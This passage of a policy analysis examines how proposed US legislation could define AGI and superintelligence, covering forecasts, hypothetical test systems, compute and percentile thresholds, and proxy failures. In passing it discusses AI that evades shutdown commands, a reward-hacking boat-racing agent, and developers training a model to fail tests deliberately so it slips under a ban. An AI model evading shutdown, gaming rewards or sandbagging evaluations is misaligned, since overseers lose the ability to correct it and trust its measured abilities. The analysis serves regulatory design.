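Forecasts of AGI seem to offer another way to measure the gap, since different forecasters compare AI with different human baselines. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave 2047.

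Forecasters on the public site Metaculus predict when AI will meet lower standards. In late July 2026 they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, explore an old video game and score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions test. They expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. That system must pass a harder Turing test, achieve higher exam scores and assemble a model car.

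| Forecast | What the AI must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | pass a few tests, including SAT mathematics at the 75th percentile | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | pass harder tests and assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
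| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | the same | 2050 |

Different people made the forecasts for the weakest and strongest standards, and they may disagree about the speed of AI progress as much as about definitions. The 22-year gap between their forecasts is therefore not an estimate of how long AI will need to get from one standard to the other. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, while the institute chose its panel. Even within the institute's survey, experts and superforecasters differed by three years on the same question.

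The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Half of that is 40 percent, so the panel's implied chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40 percent than to 50. Without the condition, the median date would be later.

The comparison between the two Metaculus questions is cleaner, because many of the same people probably answered both. The forecast for the harder question is about four years later, but that question also includes a physical task, so some of the delay may reflect doubts about robots rather than about cognitive ability. The institute's definition raises both the percentile and the breadth, and we can't tell from its forecasts how much each contributes.

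Forecasts can also shift a great deal when the standard barely changes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two standards should be close, but the forecasts were 69 years apart.

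A legislature that wants to know how much time separates a median trigger from superintelligence should therefore ask the same group of forecasters about both. The questions would need to cover the same tasks and permitted tools, and differ only in which human the AI has to beat.

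## Wordings that keep the AGI and superintelligence lines apart

Drafters can compare definitions of superintelligence by applying each one to the same few systems. Four hypothetical systems bring out the main differences:

- *Median* performs exactly at the adult median on every cognitive task.
- *Fleet* is a million copies of Median, all running at ten times human speed.
- *Specialist* beats every expert at mathematics and coding but is below the adult median at everything else.
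- *Polymath* beats every expert at everything.

Only Polymath is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, while Median is AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it. A wording that keeps the two lines apart has to ban Polymath and leave Median legal. Fleet and Specialist are harder cases, because neither is superintelligent but either could be dangerous.

The "broad range" and "most domains" wordings in the table resemble the definitions that Sanders and Casar published in September 2026, and the "all humans" wording follows the Statement on Superintelligence. The percentile rule needs a fuller text, for example:

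> No person may develop or deploy an AI system that scores above the 99th percentile of working practitioners, under the 2027 norms, on at least 90 of the 100 tasks in Schedule A. The Department of Artificial Intelligence shall set the norms, run the tests and publish the results.

| Does the wording ban the system? | Median | Fleet | Specialist | Polymath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "match or exceed human performance across a broad range" | depends on "human" | depends on "human" and "system" | depends on "broad range" | yes |
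| "exceeds human performance across most domains" | no, but only just | depends on "human" and "system" | no, on any ordinary list of domains | yes |
| "exceeds the median adult on most tasks" | no, but only just | depends on "system" | depends on the task list | yes |
| "significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | no | no | no | depends on "significantly" |
| Percentile rule | no | no | no | yes, if the tasks are hard enough |

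### Explaining the uncertain results

Median matches the typical adult on every task, so "match or exceed" covers it if "human" means the typical adult but not if it means the best human. The two wordings that say "exceeds" exclude it because a tie is not enough. That exemption matters very little if the comparison is with the typical adult. If a regulator tests Median on 100 tasks, and small random errors push each result above or below the true score, Median will appear to beat the typical adult on more than half of the tasks about 46 percent of the time. A slight upgrade would put it above the typical adult on every task.

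For Fleet, the answer depends on whether "AI system" means one copy or the whole deployment, and whether speed and volume count as performance. A single copy summarises a contract no better than the typical adult, but it summarises ten times as many in an hour, and Fleet as a whole summarises more than any individual can. A drafter who wants to cover Fleet should say that copies under common control form one system. A drafter who wants to exclude it should specify that the regulator tests a single copy and scores only the quality of its work.

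Fleet stays legal under the "all humans" wording and the percentile rule because running more copies doesn't add a skill that every copy lacks. The median adult can't read an X-ray, and a million copies with the same limitation still can't do a radiologist's job. If the copies could learn radiology and share what they learned, the regulator would soon be assessing a more capable system than Fleet.

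Whether a definition covers Specialist depends on how broad its abilities are, not on the meaning of "human", because Specialist beats everyone at what it does well. A prosecutor could call mathematics and coding a "broad range" because they include cryptography, engineering calculations, statistical forecasting and much of finance. To satisfy "most domains", the prosecutor would have to divide those two fields into more domains than all other fields combined, and a court would probably reject that division. "Most tasks" is easier to satisfy, because a list based on the work that AI companies sell could easily be more than half coding tasks.

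Polymath is the only system that every wording should cover, but the "all humans" wording might not cover it. If Polymath scores 91 on a chemistry test and the world's best chemist scores 90, its developer could deny that it "significantly" outperforms her. Congress could define "significantly outperforms" as, for instance, winning at least nine of ten blind comparisons with a leading practitioner. An AI that only matched the practitioner would have about a 1 percent chance of winning that many.

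Proving that an AI outperforms "all humans" is also difficult, since the defence can always suggest that somebody the regulator never tested would have done better. A percentile avoids this problem, but under the sample rule, no system can score above the practitioners' 99th percentile on a task if more than 1 percent of them get a perfect score. If Schedule A had 11 such tasks, no AI could pass on more than 89, and the ban would never apply.

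The simplest repair to the Sanders–Casar definition would be to replace "human cognitive performance" with "the cognitive performance of the most capable humans", and "most domains" with "nearly all domains". TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors may soon be able to make that change. The repair would leave Fleet and Specialist legal, though, so a legislature worried about them needs something besides a better comparator.

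### Licensing below, prohibition above

A law could set two thresholds. Developers whose AI reaches the lower one would need a licence or have to pause, and nobody would be allowed to build a system that reaches the upper one. The choice of which humans to compare the AI with then matters less at the lower threshold, because a mistake there causes delay and paperwork rather than a prison sentence.

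The Sanders–Casar bill already has this structure, but its lower threshold is based on training compute, not on a comparison with people. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version, H.R. 10538, generally defines an advanced AI system as one whose developer used at least 10^25 computing operations to train it. The secretary of the new department would adjust that number every year. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

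This threshold is well below human level for a model of recent design. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, where 100 matches a well-educated adult. The pause would therefore cover GPT-4, a 2023 model that nobody seriously calls a superintelligence.

The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Until then, as The Standard explains, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy unreleased ones. Read literally, that would also stop a company from retraining a released model to refuse dangerous requests. Congress could also make the pause permanent, without voting to do so, by not funding the department's staff.

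Roll Call reported that after the pause, companies would submit their plans to the department before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperative. These powers would let the department handle Fleet and Specialist case by case. For instance, it could license Fleet for ten thousand copies instead of a million, or Specialist only for customers who don't do AI research.

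The licensing system also gives a court a reason to read "human" as the best human. The most capable current systems probably outperform the typical adult on most tasks that people do by reading and writing. If the ban started at the typical adult's level, the department would have very few general-purpose systems left to approve. Courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect, a principle the Supreme Court applied in *Corley v. United States* (2009). The prosecution could reply that the department would still approve large specialised models, such as those for the "medical breakthroughs" that Casar told reporters he was excited about.

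As algorithms improve, the secretary would have to keep lowering the compute threshold to cover the same abilities. Annual adjustment allows this, but it also lets a secretary who dislikes the pause raise the threshold until it covers almost nobody, unless the final law limits how far it can move. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 gives the executive less freedom. It sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and according to Congress Docket's summary, the Secretary of Energy can propose another definition, but Congress has to approve it.

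A legislature could use computation to decide which AIs the regulator tests and human comparison to decide what the regulator does next. For example, every training run above 10^25 operations could require a licence, with a test each time the total doubled. The regulator would then have six sets of results before the run reached 10^27. If the AI passed the median adult on most tasks, the licence could limit its speed, number of copies and use in AI research. If it approached the 99th percentile of practitioners, the developer would have to stop.

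This arrangement only partly solves the problem that nobody can compare a model with people until the model exists. Abilities can improve sharply between two tests, and developers can make a finished model more capable with better software around it, which adds nothing to the training total.

The upper threshold could also be adjustable. OpenAI has described raising limits on intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar, whereas Sanders wants a permanent prohibition. An adjustable threshold would do less harm if it were first set too low. But it would give companies a reason to lobby for every increase, and whoever controlled it could abolish the ban in stages.

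### Banning the capability to disempower humanity

The bill also defines superintelligence without comparing AI to humans, as AI with "sufficient capabilities" to destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described this clause in two different ways. Their summary of 3 September included AI that could disempower humanity by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", but their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, mentions only overthrowing it. Overthrowing is a much higher standard, since a system that ran a large disinformation campaign might undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it.

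This clause sorts the four systems by how dangerous they are, not by how closely they resemble people. Median is legal because a typical adult can't overthrow a government. Polymath is probably illegal. Fleet might be illegal if its copies can coordinate and reach enough computers, bank accounts and human helpers. Specialist could break into critical infrastructure, but it plans and persuades worse than the typical adult, so it might be unable to exploit the break-in. The Los Angeles Times describes the clause as covering AI that can "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Under that wording, the clause wouldn't cover an AI that could only plan or only execute it.

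A common objection to bans of this kind is that they define AI by its outcome, which a court can establish only after it has happened. This is tolerable for tax evasion, because the authorities can recover the money years later and a tax still raises revenue if most people pay it. It is useless for extinction, because no court would be left to enforce the law. A law against "AI that causes human extinction" therefore has to specify something a regulator can detect beforehand.

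Arms control works this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, and inspectors can weigh plutonium long before anyone builds a bomb. The objection is strong against campaign slogans but weaker against detailed plans such as the MIRI draft, which already limits computation for this reason.

The objection to the bill's clause is also weaker than it first appears, because a capability exists before anyone uses it. US law defines a machine gun partly by its ability to fire more than one shot with a single function of the trigger. An examiner can test this at a range, so the police don't have to wait for a shooting. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries, applies its strictest controls to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Engineers can calculate payload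 and range from the design.

No one can test whether an AI could disempower humanity, so experts would have to infer the answer from simpler abilities and would often disagree. The word "sufficient" also does not specify how likely success must be. A system with little chance of succeeding as a single copy may have a much better chance as a thousand copies, unless the first failure alerts everyone.

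Capability also depends on access. A developer could argue that a model on a sealed computer can't execute anything, even though an employee could connect it to the internet in a minute. In their summary, Sanders and Casar applied the phrase "can easily be modified" to the comparison with humans but not to disempowerment. A better clause would define capability as what the system could do with internet access, ordinary software tools and money.

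Prosecutors would struggle to prove any of this beyond reasonable doubt. The clause would work better in licensing, where Congress could require the developer to show that its system lacks the capability and let the department refuse approval if the evidence is weak. Prosecutors could then charge a developer with operating without approval, which is easy to prove.

The bill's precursor characteristics are an attempt to list the simpler abilities. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, the list includes evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, besides those already mentioned, such as helping to design weapons. Evaluators can test for evasion and cyberattacks in a simulated computer network. The list would probably cover Specialist, which could automate much of the mathematics and programming in AI research, even though it performs far below the typical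 adult on most tasks.

However, this list conflicts with the department's duties. The release of 23 September says the department will supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. But the bill makes it illegal to possess a system with those capabilities. A company that found such a capability during testing and asked the department to help remove it would be admitting to a violation, so its lawyers might advise it to test less. Congress could prevent this by protecting developers who promptly report a dangerous capability and stop using the system until they have removed that capability.

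### How test batteries fail as proxies

Computation, lists of abilities and sets of tests are proxies, measurable substitutes for something the law can't measure directly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines what happens when a proxy no longer serves a rule's purpose. It takes the idea from AI research. For example, in 2016 OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding points instead of finishing position, and the AI learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses without completing the course.

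Laws can fail in a similar way. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required manufacturers of digital recorders to pay royalties, because Congress expected digital tape to become the standard way to copy music at home. The Act's detailed definitions excluded recordings on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act didn't cover the Rio because it copied music only from a hard drive. The court acknowledged that its decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

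The 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibited placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union deliberately worked around this wording by developing missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to prohibit these missiles until 1979, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

A developer could do much the same with the sample percentile rule. If its AI outperforms the 99th percentile of practitioners on all 100 tasks, the company could train it to fail 11 of the least valuable, such as crossword puzzles. The AI would then outperform that percentile on only 89 tasks and be legal, but it would keep every dangerous ability. The department could make this harder by secretly drawing its 100 tasks from a pool of 1,000. Training the AI to fail 11 tasks in the pool would affect only about one task in the test,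 so the developer would have to weaken it on more than a tenth of the pool to be reasonably sure of staying legal.

A broader law, by contrast, risks covering too much. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Read literally, it covers people who share a password with a partner or check social media at work against company policy, and prosecutors charged several defendants on theories like these before courts narrowed the law. Prosecutors could similarly apply "match or exceed human performance across a broad range" to ordinary chatbots.

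Some mismatch between a proxy and its purpose is acceptable. The Institute for Law & AI borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who compares a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with an instruction to "drive safely". People can sometimes drive safely at 60 or dangerously at 50, but the number is much easier to obey and enforce. A test battery can be useful for the same reason, as long as it doesn't miss the most dangerous cases. A missed case could do more harm than the one crash a driver at 50 can cause, because an AI that passes on 89 tasks could be almost as capable as Polymath.

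The article recommends using as few proxies as possible, reviewing them often and stating the rule's purpose in its text. A purpose clause would be especially useful in a superintelligence ban. If the Act said it aimed to prevent AI more capable than the most capable people, a judge could hardly read "human" as the median adult, and the department would know what its test battery should detect. A legislature that wants an early trigger could state that purpose instead.

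Regular review of the test battery creates a problem for a criminal law, because a company might begin a year-long training run under one battery and finish it under another. Congress could apply each new battery only to runs that start after its publication, but developers would then have a reason to start large runs just before every revision. As a compromise, Congress could apply the new battery to licensing decisions about runs already under way and the old one to criminal charges over those runs.
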